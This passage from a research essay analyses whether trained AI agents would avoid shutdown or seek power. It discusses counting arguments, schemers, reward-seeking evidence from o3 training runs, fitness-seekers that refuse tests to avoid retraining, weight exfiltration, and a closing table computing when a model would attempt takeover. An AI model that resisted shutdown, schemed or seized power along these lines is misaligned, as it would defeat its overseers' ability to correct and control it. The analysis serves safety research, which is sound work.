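| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 99 | 99% |

These figures are minimums. When V is 10, a goal favours shutdown over x only if it assigns the shutdown state at least ten times the value of x. If we draw both values evenly between 0 and 1, this happens 5 percent of the time, so with a single alternative 95 percent of goals favour avoiding shutdown.

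But this large margin comes from counting the shutdown state's reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting that reward forever. The right choice depends on the goal. A robot that wants to spend as long as possible cleaning gets no more reward once it is off, but a robot that wants the house to be clean may value the house being clean tomorrow whether or not it is still running.

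### Testing the simpler assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold. The assumption that there are finitely many states and actions matters less than the others, because any digital system satisfies it.

**The agent learns a goal.** *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some support for this in small mazes. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training required the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. But when they gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted its usual choice in about 90 percent of the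 remaining pairings. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if they had goals, though an agent drawn only to certain shapes could have produced the same results without planning.

Even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in the way the theorems require. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, uses a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that searching through more and more plans would turn up ones with mistakenly low estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator. Their prediction is plausible for a network that has learned only from records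 of past operations. It is less reassuring about an agent trained on long tasks, where a plan that the agent wrongly rates highly fails and earns no reward.

**The argument assumes that rewards are never negative.** Suppose a goal gives every state in the new situation, including shutdown, a reward of −0.1. With γ at 0.9, staying on forever is worth −1 and shutting down is worth −0.1, so the agent shuts down. Swapping rewards between states changes nothing because they are all equal. Brown and Young used a similar penalty, subtracting 0.1 for every step that did not reach the object, to encourage their agents to finish quickly.

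**The agent cares enough about the future.** If a state is ten steps away, V is γ⁹/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, V is about 3.9, so the state counts towards n. When γ is 0.7, V is only about 0.13 and the state no longer counts. As γ approaches 1, every reachable state that the agent can keep returning to eventually counts.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that no state from training is reachable from the new state. This holds in CoinRun, because a level with the coin in the middle never turns into a level with the coin at the end. It rarely holds for a coding agent, which might come across a password that it should not use and then go back to ordinary programming. But the proof can work without this assumption. The assumption ensures that training has not fixed the values we want to swap, so if some of the reachable states appeared in training, we can leave them out of n.

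A bigger problem is that a swap can also turn a compatible goal into an incompatible one. Suppose a robot spent its training in a room with an unlocked door and never went through it. A goal that gave an enormous value to something in the next room would have made going through the door the best action, so that goal does not fit the robot's behaviour. Swapping values in the next room can produce such a goal from a compatible one. Krakovna and Kramar reason that these swaps are harmless because they leave the rewards received in training unchanged, but this is enough only if training offered no route to the unvisited states. A defender could fairly reply that a real robot may never have found out what was in the next room, so its staying put tells us little about what it would want there. But that robot is no longer choosing the best action for its goal, as the definition of the set requires.

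### Whether training draws goals at random

The remaining assumption is that the learned goal is equally likely to be any member of the training-compatible set. Without it, n/(n + 1) is only a share of the possible goals, not the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

The CoinRun agent is evidence against the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar mention two types of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end, but their definition allows vastly more, because a compatible goal can give any values to levels where the coin is somewhere new. It might reward jumping on the spot in some of them and running into a wall in others. An agent with a randomly picked goal would almost certainly have done something pointless in the new levels, but the CoinRun agent ran competently to the end.

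*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a similar inference about "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well, a non-schemer must want something fairly specific, such as gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them over the long term and sees good performance as a way to get power. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

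This is a *counting argument*, which infers that a trait is likely because most possible goals would produce it. Carlsmith does not accept it in this strict form. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we know nothing else, we might guess that he ate at a Chinese one, but if he prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants may hardly matter. Training may likewise favour one class of models over another.

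Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large number. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and a large model may be trained for more than a million. The numbers are invented, and training will do this only if it favours models that do not scheme. He still gives weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument, which holds that because there are many ways to become a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids it.

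### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reject both versions. They point out that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to *overfit*, which means getting the training examples right and failing on new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Even with the answers to the 992 training problems fixed, the number of ways to answer the rest is more than 430 million digits long, and in nearly all of them most of the answers are wrong. Yet trained networks do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

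Networks can represent the bad solutions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training some to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but did no better than guessing on others. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5 percent of new examples right. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad solutions even though they are nearby.

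This is very strong evidence that training does not select at random from everything that fits the examples, but it is weaker evidence about which goals training favours. The CoinRun agent did not overfit, since it could run through levels it had never seen, but it still had the wrong goal. Carlsmith replied in an online discussion that a schemer also generalises well in this sense, because it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. To rule out schemers, we would need to identify what makes training favour solutions that generalise and show that schemers lack it.

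Carlsmith also defended some kind of counting when we have little else to go on. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and we have no other evidence, it makes sense to spread our suspicion widely. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the town has ten cinemas for every golf course, this tells us that he likes golf but not much about where he eats.

Belrose and Pope think the worry depends on treating an agent's goal as more definite than the behaviour it explains. They compare it to an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies wants flies or small black dots. Natural selection would have favoured a frog that snapped at the dots just as much, because the dots were usually flies. They think the question has no precise answer and doesn't need one, since evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely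 to meet. This resolves the puzzle for everyday situations. But we may not be able to tell from the training record what an agent will do when it first has a chance to gain power, whether we speak of goals or of patterns of behaviour.

### What to count

Anyone who starts from a uniform probability also has to specify what it is uniform over. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on an online forum, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this difficulty. Suppose we draw a straight line at random across a circle and want the probability that it is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. Each method treats something different as uniform, and the question doesn't specify which to use.

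For a neural network, we could count goals, behaviours or settings of the weights. Turner thinks weights are the most sensible choice, because many settings can produce the same behaviour, and some evidence suggests that training tends to find the behaviours produced by the most settings. But nobody yet knows how to count the settings that produce schemers or agents that avoid shutdown.

In the comments on the post, a defender of counting argued that the choice hardly matters, because goals that are friendly to people make up a tiny fraction of the whole on almost any reasonable description. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but selection can still reliably produce legs. The defender agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the odds, and suggested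 as an illustration that the chance of friendliness might be close to zero for a random network and about 50% after training.

Thorstad makes a similar point about relabelled values. He disputes what he thinks is the most natural reading of the theorems, that an agent that accepts shutdown was lucky because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many relabelled sets of values that favour staying on. He says that he could not easily have grown up preferring to rob the old lady in the previous section's example, and that an agent that has learned about values from reasonably well-chosen data is in a similar position. Even if its moral learning is far from perfect, he argues, it should be able to work out that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

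This is convincing when the alternative to shutdown is an obvious atrocity, but many alternatives are much closer to what developers want. A coding agent that works for days has to value finishing its task, and slightly different training could easily give it relabelled values, so that it values finishing a little more than stopping when someone asks.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young show what an alternative to counting might look like. Their maze agents' preferences depended heavily on how the agents were trained. Preferences among new objects tended to depend more on shape than on colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second had none of them.

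The researchers built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. The model predicted the agents' choices much better than a rule that gave every outcome the same probability. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage.

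The experiment used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and none of the objects gave the agents any power. So we cannot infer from it whether training makes large models more or less likely to avoid shutdown. But it is direct evidence that training does not draw goals uniformly, even when many goals fit equally well.

A small example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned over 10,000 episodes to shut down whenever a red light comes on. Its developers move it to a new warehouse, where the light comes on and the robot can either shut down or go to one of 99 places and stay there. Consider 100 goals that fit the training because they all favour shutting down at a red light in the old warehouse. In the new one, each goal gives a value of 1 to a different option and 0 to the rest, so 99 of the 100 favour avoiding shutdown. If training is equally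 likely to produce each goal, the robot has a 99 percent chance of avoiding shutdown.

Now suppose that training favours goals that are simpler to specify, and that each additional yes-or-no choice needed to specify a goal halves its probability. (Carlsmith mentions some evidence that networks favour simpler functions, though he had not looked into it closely.) The rule "shut down when the light is red" covers both warehouses. Each of the other 99 goals needs an exception for the new warehouse, which we can say takes three choices, and must then pick out one of 99 places, which takes seven because 2⁷ is 128. Each of these goals is therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than the simple rule:

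P(avoids shutdown) = (99/1,024) / (1 + 99/1,024) ≈ 0.09

The robot now shuts down with a probability of about 91 percent. Adding more places does not make the robot more likely to avoid shutdown, because selecting any one of them then takes more choices. With 9,900 places, the probability of avoiding shutdown is about 7 percent, whereas the uniform count gives more than 99.9 percent.

The same preference for simple goals can also make shutdown less likely than the count implies. Suppose the light never came on during training, so the robot learned only to keep working, and in the new warehouse it can either keep working or shut down. With two options, the count gives a 50 percent chance of shutdown. But the goal "keep working" now covers both warehouses, while a goal that favours shutting down in the new one needs the exception. The second goal is therefore eight times less likely, so the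 robot avoids shutdown with a probability of 8/9, or about 89 percent.

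## What gradient training strengthens

Whether the warehouse robot shuts down depends on which goals its training favours. But a training program compares attempts at a task, not goals, and adjusts the weights accordingly, so it helps to know which actions a single adjustment strengthens.

### The policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a family of methods called policy gradients. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, reduces them to one line:

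Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to act a in situation s. An act can be a single token or a whole answer.
- ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to shift the weights θ to make that act more likely.
- A, the advantage, is how much better the reward was than expected.

After the policy tries an action, training makes that action more likely if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

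In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If a coding agent tries four times to repair a program, one attempt might succeed and receive a reward of 1 while the other three fail and receive 0. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 1, because the others averaged 0. Each failed attempt has an advantage of −1/3, because the other three averaged 1/3. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would be 0 and the weights would not change.

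Lambert notes that methods of this kind apply the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If the successful attempt began with a search for passwords on the computer, the update makes that search more likely too, whether or not it contributed. As with lucky successes, the effect of a useless search mostly averages out. But a search that helps even slightly will become more common, although nobody asked for it and the network doesn't need to represent why it helps.

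Training can directly strengthen only acts that the policy has tried, however much reward an untried act would have earned. An act with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts, but an act with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a million. An untried act can still become more likely indirectly, because all acts depend on the same weights and a shift that favours one act also affects similar ones.

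The starting probabilities matter even for acts that the policy does try. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a mathematical analysis from July 2026, gives each act a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Each update changes the score in proportion to the act's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For example, an agent that needs access to a file might ask for it 20 percent of the time, take it without asking 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fail. Asking and taking both earn 1, and failing earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so asking and taking both have an advantage of 0.7, but the score for asking rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the score for taking by only 0.07. Asking was twice as likely as taking and is now about 2.15 times as likely. The gap keeps widening,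 even though both acts earn the same reward. If the agent had started out taking more often than asking, the same rewards would have widened the gap in favor of taking.

Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly but could cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare at the start, training first teaches the model to work honestly, then moves it towards cheating. In this simple setting, a low starting probability only delays the act with the highest reward. With small batches, a few lucky attempts at cheating can make this shift happen sooner. Geodesic offers these results as a source of hypotheses about language models, since a real network has far more than three possible acts and trains on many different tasks.

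### Benefits that arrive too late

To strengthen an action, a reward also has to come in the same episode. Suppose a coding agent copies a password into its notes during one episode, and the password helps it finish a different task in another episode the next day. The reward for that task strengthens reading the notes and using the password, but not the copying, which happened in the earlier episode. If the agent had copied and used the password within one episode, the update would have strengthened both.

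For this reason, Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an episode* defines an episode as the period of time to which the gradients are directly sensitive. If developers give one reward for the combined work of many conversations, all of that work belongs to the same episode. Training on longer tasks therefore gives more kinds of preparation, including gathering resources, time to help before the reward arrives.

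Carlsmith describes a case in which training can favour a longer-term goal anyway. A company might want a model to maximise the company's long-term profit, and reward it now for actions that look likely to do so. If the company judges well, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. It is still the company's present opinion about future profit that affects the weights, not the profit itself.

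### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a term that discourages the policy from moving far from the model it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write what training then tries to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL measures how far the new policy π has drifted from it. KL is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers x that the new policy gives. β sets how large the penalty for drifting is.

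At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every answer, where r(x) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows very quickly with its reward. Korbak and colleagues compare this to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

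Suppose that in some situation the starting model grabs extra resources with probability 0.001, and that doing so earns 1 more than any other action. The odds of grabbing them start at 0.001/0.999, and the optimum multiplies these odds by exp(1/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises to about 0.96. When β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the probability rises to about 0.007.

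| β | Factor | Optimum if the act starts at 0.001 | Optimum if it starts at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

We can check the result by comparing the added reward with the penalty for drift. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.96 adds about 0.96 to the average reward and creates a drift of about 6.4. The penalty is 0.64 at β = 0.1, which is less than the added reward, so the change is worthwhile, but at β = 0.5 the penalty rises to 3.2 and outweighs the reward. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the reward for grabbing resources has the same effect as halving β.

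These figures describe an ideal optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. With a small enough β, the formula gives a high final probability even to an act that starts at one in a trillion, but the policy would almost certainly never sample such an act during training. The formula also treats each answer's probability as if it could be adjusted separately, whereas a network's answers all depend on the same weights.

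The penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), it often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. Lambert writes that most training on human preferences still used such a penalty as of 2026, but many developers turn it off when they train models to reason on tasks with automatic checks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as work that omits it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on whatever earns the most reward. A rare and highly rewarded act then stays rare only if the model fails to try it or training ends early enough.

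### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. In policy-gradient training, reward changes the agent's weights, and the agent need not value reward or even have a concept of it. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise reward, but in Turner's view it is a mistake to conclude from this that a sufficiently capable agent will want reward and take control of whatever supplies it.

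He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button to give it reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that lead to reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But it has never earned reward by thinking about it, so training has given the robot no particular tendency to press the button.

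Turner argued that training selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun, just as strongly as it selects for high reward. This was a response to the common argument that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution similarly selected for having descendants, but people mostly want other things.

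Part of Turner's case relies on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about tidying up could foresee that pressing the reward button would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy, so it would leave the button alone to protect its current goal. The researcher Quintin Pope observed that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. An agent that cares nothing for reward could therefore have a reason to seek power over the reward process, provided it plans ahead and cares about keeping its goal.

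Turner has since withdrawn his argument that an agent, like a person, would develop other values long before it learned what reward was. A language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what will score well and this raises its reward, the update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers agents that pursue reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

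*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, argues that training might strengthen reasoning about reward because asking what the grader will check is useful in nearly all tasks, while a skill like sorting a list is useful in only some. In the essay's mathematical model, training on a wider range of tasks makes reasoning about reward more likely to dominate task-specific habits. This result requires that reasoning about reward initially perform better on average than those habits and carry over to new tasks at least as well. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, which the essay calls probably unrealistic.

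*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. A model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Then they gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

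| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This is strong evidence that the model's behavior late in training depended on its belief about what the grader wanted.

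It is weaker evidence against Turner's prediction, which is about agents that would choose reward over finishing the task and would interfere with the reward signal to get that reward. The o3 models only had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds of model would break the promise, but they would have very different uses for power.

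### Three routes to power-seeking

Training could lead to power-seeking by at least three routes, and the argument from instrumental convergence covers only one of them. An example that illustrates the differences is an agent that maintains a company's software and finds an administrator's password it isn't permitted to use.

An agent might take a password out of habit. If gaining extra access often helped it finish tasks during training, the gradient updates will have made it more likely to take access, whether or not it thinks about why. We should expect it to take passwords in situations that resemble its training, including some where they are useless, as an apple-gathering system kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. We should not expect it to seek unfamiliar kinds of power or prepare for benefits that come after the episode ends.

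Developers can encourage such habits unintentionally. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For instance, a developer might give partial credit for gaining access to a server because access usually comes before a successful repair. Training would then strengthen gaining access even when no repair follows.

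Alternatively, the agent might have learned a goal and be able to plan. It would then take the password only if it expected this to serve the goal and the risk of getting caught wasn't too high. This is the route Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Like the firm that recalculates its price every morning, such an agent can respond to opportunities that its training never included, even a first chance to escape human control. But predictions about its behavior depend on what the goal is, how far into the future it extends and what else the agent cares about.

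The agent might also be imitating human text. Pretraining gives some probability to any behavior that people have written about, including that of ambitious employees, thieves and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. If so, the agent is more likely to take the password when the situation reads like the start of such a story, or when its instructions cast it as a ruthless character. A change of wording could then change what it does even if the password remains equally useful.

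These differences suggest some tests. If an agent still takes the password when it is plainly useless, planning is probably not the explanation. If it stops when someone describes the same situation in duller language, imitation becomes more likely. Planning is the best explanation if the agent takes an opportunity of a kind that neither its training nor familiar stories would have suggested, and does so only when this serves a consistent goal.

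The routes can also combine. In the drift calculation, reward could make resource grabbing common only if the starting model already did it one time in a thousand, and those first attempts could easily have come from imitation. Training might then turn the act into a habit, or it might instead strengthen a more general way of thinking, such as checking at the start of every task whether more access would help. *Physics of RL* notes that its analysis of reasoning about reward applies equally to seeking power as a means, if that helps in enough of the training tasks. An agent that reasoned this way would have learned from direct reinforcement to do something close to planning.

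### Motivations that fit the same training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning from acts to motivations. It treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that influence what it does. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever acts the system believes will lead to a certain result. That result could be large, such as world domination, or small, such as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" only to predict behaviour and don't assume that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

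The question is then which patterns lead to acts that cause training to strengthen those same patterns. To answer it, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. For a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by pleasing a second network that scores its work, a simplified version runs like this:

acts → tests passed and score from the second network → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

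"Influence in deployment" means the pattern still affects what the system does once people are using it. We can place any motivation on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase that influence.

Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each. One is faulty and passes only incorrect programs written to suit it. The second network gives up to five points and scores long explanations too highly.

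| What drives the agent | Tests | Second network | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to write the program its developers intended | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Wants reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Wants paperclips in the distant future, and needs to survive training to get them | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Wants to pass every test, and separately likes long explanations | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last three agents earn the same reward by doing the same things, so selecting for reward on these tasks doesn't favour one over another. They illustrate three types of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris consider maximally fit, meaning that no other motivation would do more to cause its own selection. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that their influence would later bring about. An agent may also have a "kludge", their term for a mixture of narrower motivations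 that together earn as much reward as possible. The agent with the intended motivation is at a disadvantage here only because the reward is flawed.

Factors other than reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris group together as "implicit priors", decide between the three. The counting argument favours schemers, but other considerations favour fitness-seekers. An agent that simply wants reward can skip the reasoning about how reward leads to paperclips. A schemer in training may also never need to do anything except earn reward, so its paperclip goal could fade from disuse. Narrow habits are faster still, but they help less in an unfamiliar training task, where an agent that can work out what the grader rewards will do better and so be strengthened more by the update. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, though, a few narrow motivations may be enough.

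The starting model also affects which motivations training strengthens. In Geodesic's analysis, two motivations that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start increases its lead, and the training record looks the same either way. Mallen and Shlegeris add that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward. They expect that even dangerously capable systems will not reach maximum fitness, in which case the developers' intended motivation could survive despite its lower score.

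### Which motivations lead to lasting power

Schemers are the clearest case. Mallen and Shlegeris expect them to seek long-term power once deployed, almost regardless of their long-term goals. A schemer may even sacrifice some fitness to gain power. For example, it may try to copy its weights to another computer, and risk being caught if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity.

A mixture of motivations could produce almost any behavior. An agent that likes passing tests and writing long explanations may go on doing roughly what it did in training. But a mixture could also include a goal that power would help the agent achieve, and the agent might seek power when a good opportunity arose.

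Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker by exactly what they want. One kind wants reward on the current episode. It would use a bug that let it overwrite its own reward, but it does not value power that arrives after the episode. When each episode is a short coding task, it has almost no time to disempower anyone. It is more dangerous if it regards months of work as a single episode, because taking control might then be the best way to secure the reward at the end. Another kind cares only about the reward that follows from its current action. It would find a takeover even harder, since one action is rarely enough and it would choose each later action only for the reward that followed from that action.

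A third kind, the influence-seeker, aims to remain the system that does the work. Redwood Research considers it more likely to seek lasting power, because nobody can replace a system that has complete control. It usually seeks influence during the period when developers might replace it, whereas a schemer may have goals about what happens decades later.

The boundary between current and future reward may also be less sharp than these categories suggest. Anders argues in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) that a model may begin reinforcement learning with an interest in the reward of every copy that shares its weights, because the text it has read treats a named AI system as a single individual. Gradients don't reinforce helping other copies in later episodes, but they also do little to remove this interest if such help doesn't reduce reward in the current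 episode. A model that kept the interest would have a use for lasting power.

Developers add a second round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows that it will be retrained afterwards. An influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse, to avoid being retrained. If developers keep retraining until no model accepts, they may end up with a model that has the intended motivation, or with one that refuses only to preserve itself. This selection can therefore favour models that care about what happens after the episode, which the gradient alone does not do. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the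 model may well not believe it.

Mallen has since said that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, meaning an AI system's own thinking about what it wants, and that this could be the main cause of its motivations. Suppose a deployed agent mostly wants reward on the current task but also has a faint interest in some distant outcome. The interest was too weak to affect its behaviour in training, so no update removed it. The agent keeps notes that later copies will read, and only its interest in the distant outcome gives it a reason to influence those copies. Redwood Research thinks it somewhat likely that long-term goals would come to dominate in this way, though short-term motives might also shape the process. If long-term goals did dominate, the agent could come to seek lasting power without any gradient step having strengthened power-seeking.

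## When a trained model has reason to seek power

Lasting power could help an agent with a long-term goal, but seeking it might still not be the agent's best option. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out three requirements for a model to seek power that nobody intended it to have. The model must plan and act on its plans, it must care about outcomes far enough in the future for the power to be useful, and seeking power must be its best option overall. He thinks discussions of instrumental convergence, including his own 2021 analysis, tend to neglect the last requirement.

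These conditions apply to models that seek power as a means to other goals. Training might also lead a model to value power for its own sake. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside, because predicting it would depend on how training forms motivations, not on instrumental convergence.

### Planning that controls behaviour

The model must be able to search through possible plans, compare them by some standard and carry one out. The plan must also control what the model does. A language model that writes a decent business plan on request may not have chosen its words by predicting their effects. The model then has to stick to its plan over time. And the plans it considers must include one for gaining power.

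A model that doesn't consider such a plan might reject it if it did, or it might have overlooked a plan it would be willing to carry out. For example, most employees never think of embezzling from their company and would reject the idea at once if they did, whereas a thief with no conscience might not have noticed that an elderly neighbour's flat would be easy to rob. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on a model to overlook plans as the thief does, because our safety would then depend on a very capable system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

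The previous section's test, which makes a useless password available, helps separate planning from habit in a single choice. To see whether a model keeps to a plan, researchers could disrupt the plan partway through. Suppose an agent has opened an account it will need tomorrow, and the researchers delete the account overnight. An agent that is following a plan should notice and either open another account or find another way to get the same result.

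Developers who train models for long tasks are trying to produce this kind of persistence, because a week of programming or running a company requires it. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already plan, act on their plans and stick to them, at least weakly. He finds it harder to tell whether they consider plans for gaining power. He also thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from systems that don't meet these conditions.

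### Caring far enough ahead

A trained model has reason to seek power only if it has goals about some outcome in the world, and those goals extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. An agent that has to finish a program in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if using them would help.

How far ahead an agent must plan for extra power to be useful depends on how quickly it can gain that power. Suppose breaking into the computers takes two days and then doubles the agent's working speed. A ten-day task would take seven days, but a three-day task would take three and a half, so the break-in saves time only on tasks longer than four days. If a more capable agent could break in within an hour, it would save time on any task longer than two hours. As models become more capable, extra power therefore becomes useful to them over shorter planning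 horizons.

How far ahead a model cares can be tested by seeing what it gives up now for a later result. For example, a model might accept a lower score on today's task to leave the project in a better state for next month, even though by then nothing it did today can affect its reward. If it does this repeatedly and in private, it probably cares about what happens beyond the current episode.

Longer training tasks make a model more likely to care about long-term outcomes, partly because reward can then strengthen preparations that only help days later. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build models that care about the unlimited future, since customers don't usually ask for as much money as possible over all time. But customers may well want help growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A model could also develop a long horizon by accident. For example,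 a model trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how bad it would be to get caught, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how happy she is with her current life.

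If we leave aside her feelings about lying and stealing for now, she has reason to go ahead if

q × G > (1 − q) × L + N

As in the earlier inequality based on Thorstad's argument, q is the chance of success, G the gain and L the loss from failure. The new term, N, is the value of the best alternative she gives up by making the attempt.

Suppose G is 10 and L is 6. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so she will steal only if her ordinary life is worth less than 2 to her. For an AI system, G here accounts for the system's aversion to disempowering humanity, which was a separate term earlier.

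Suppose a model would value complete control at 100 and expects to get 90 by cooperating with people. If it tried to take control and failed, it would lose 50, because people would undo things it cares about. The table compares its position when takeover is easy and when it has strong rivals.

| | Easy takeover | Strong rivals | Strong rivals, nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (q) | 99% | 20% | 20% |
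| Gain from success (G) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Loss from failure (L) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Value of cooperating (N) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Value of the attempt | 98.5 | −28 | 12 |
| Does it try? | Yes | No | Yes |

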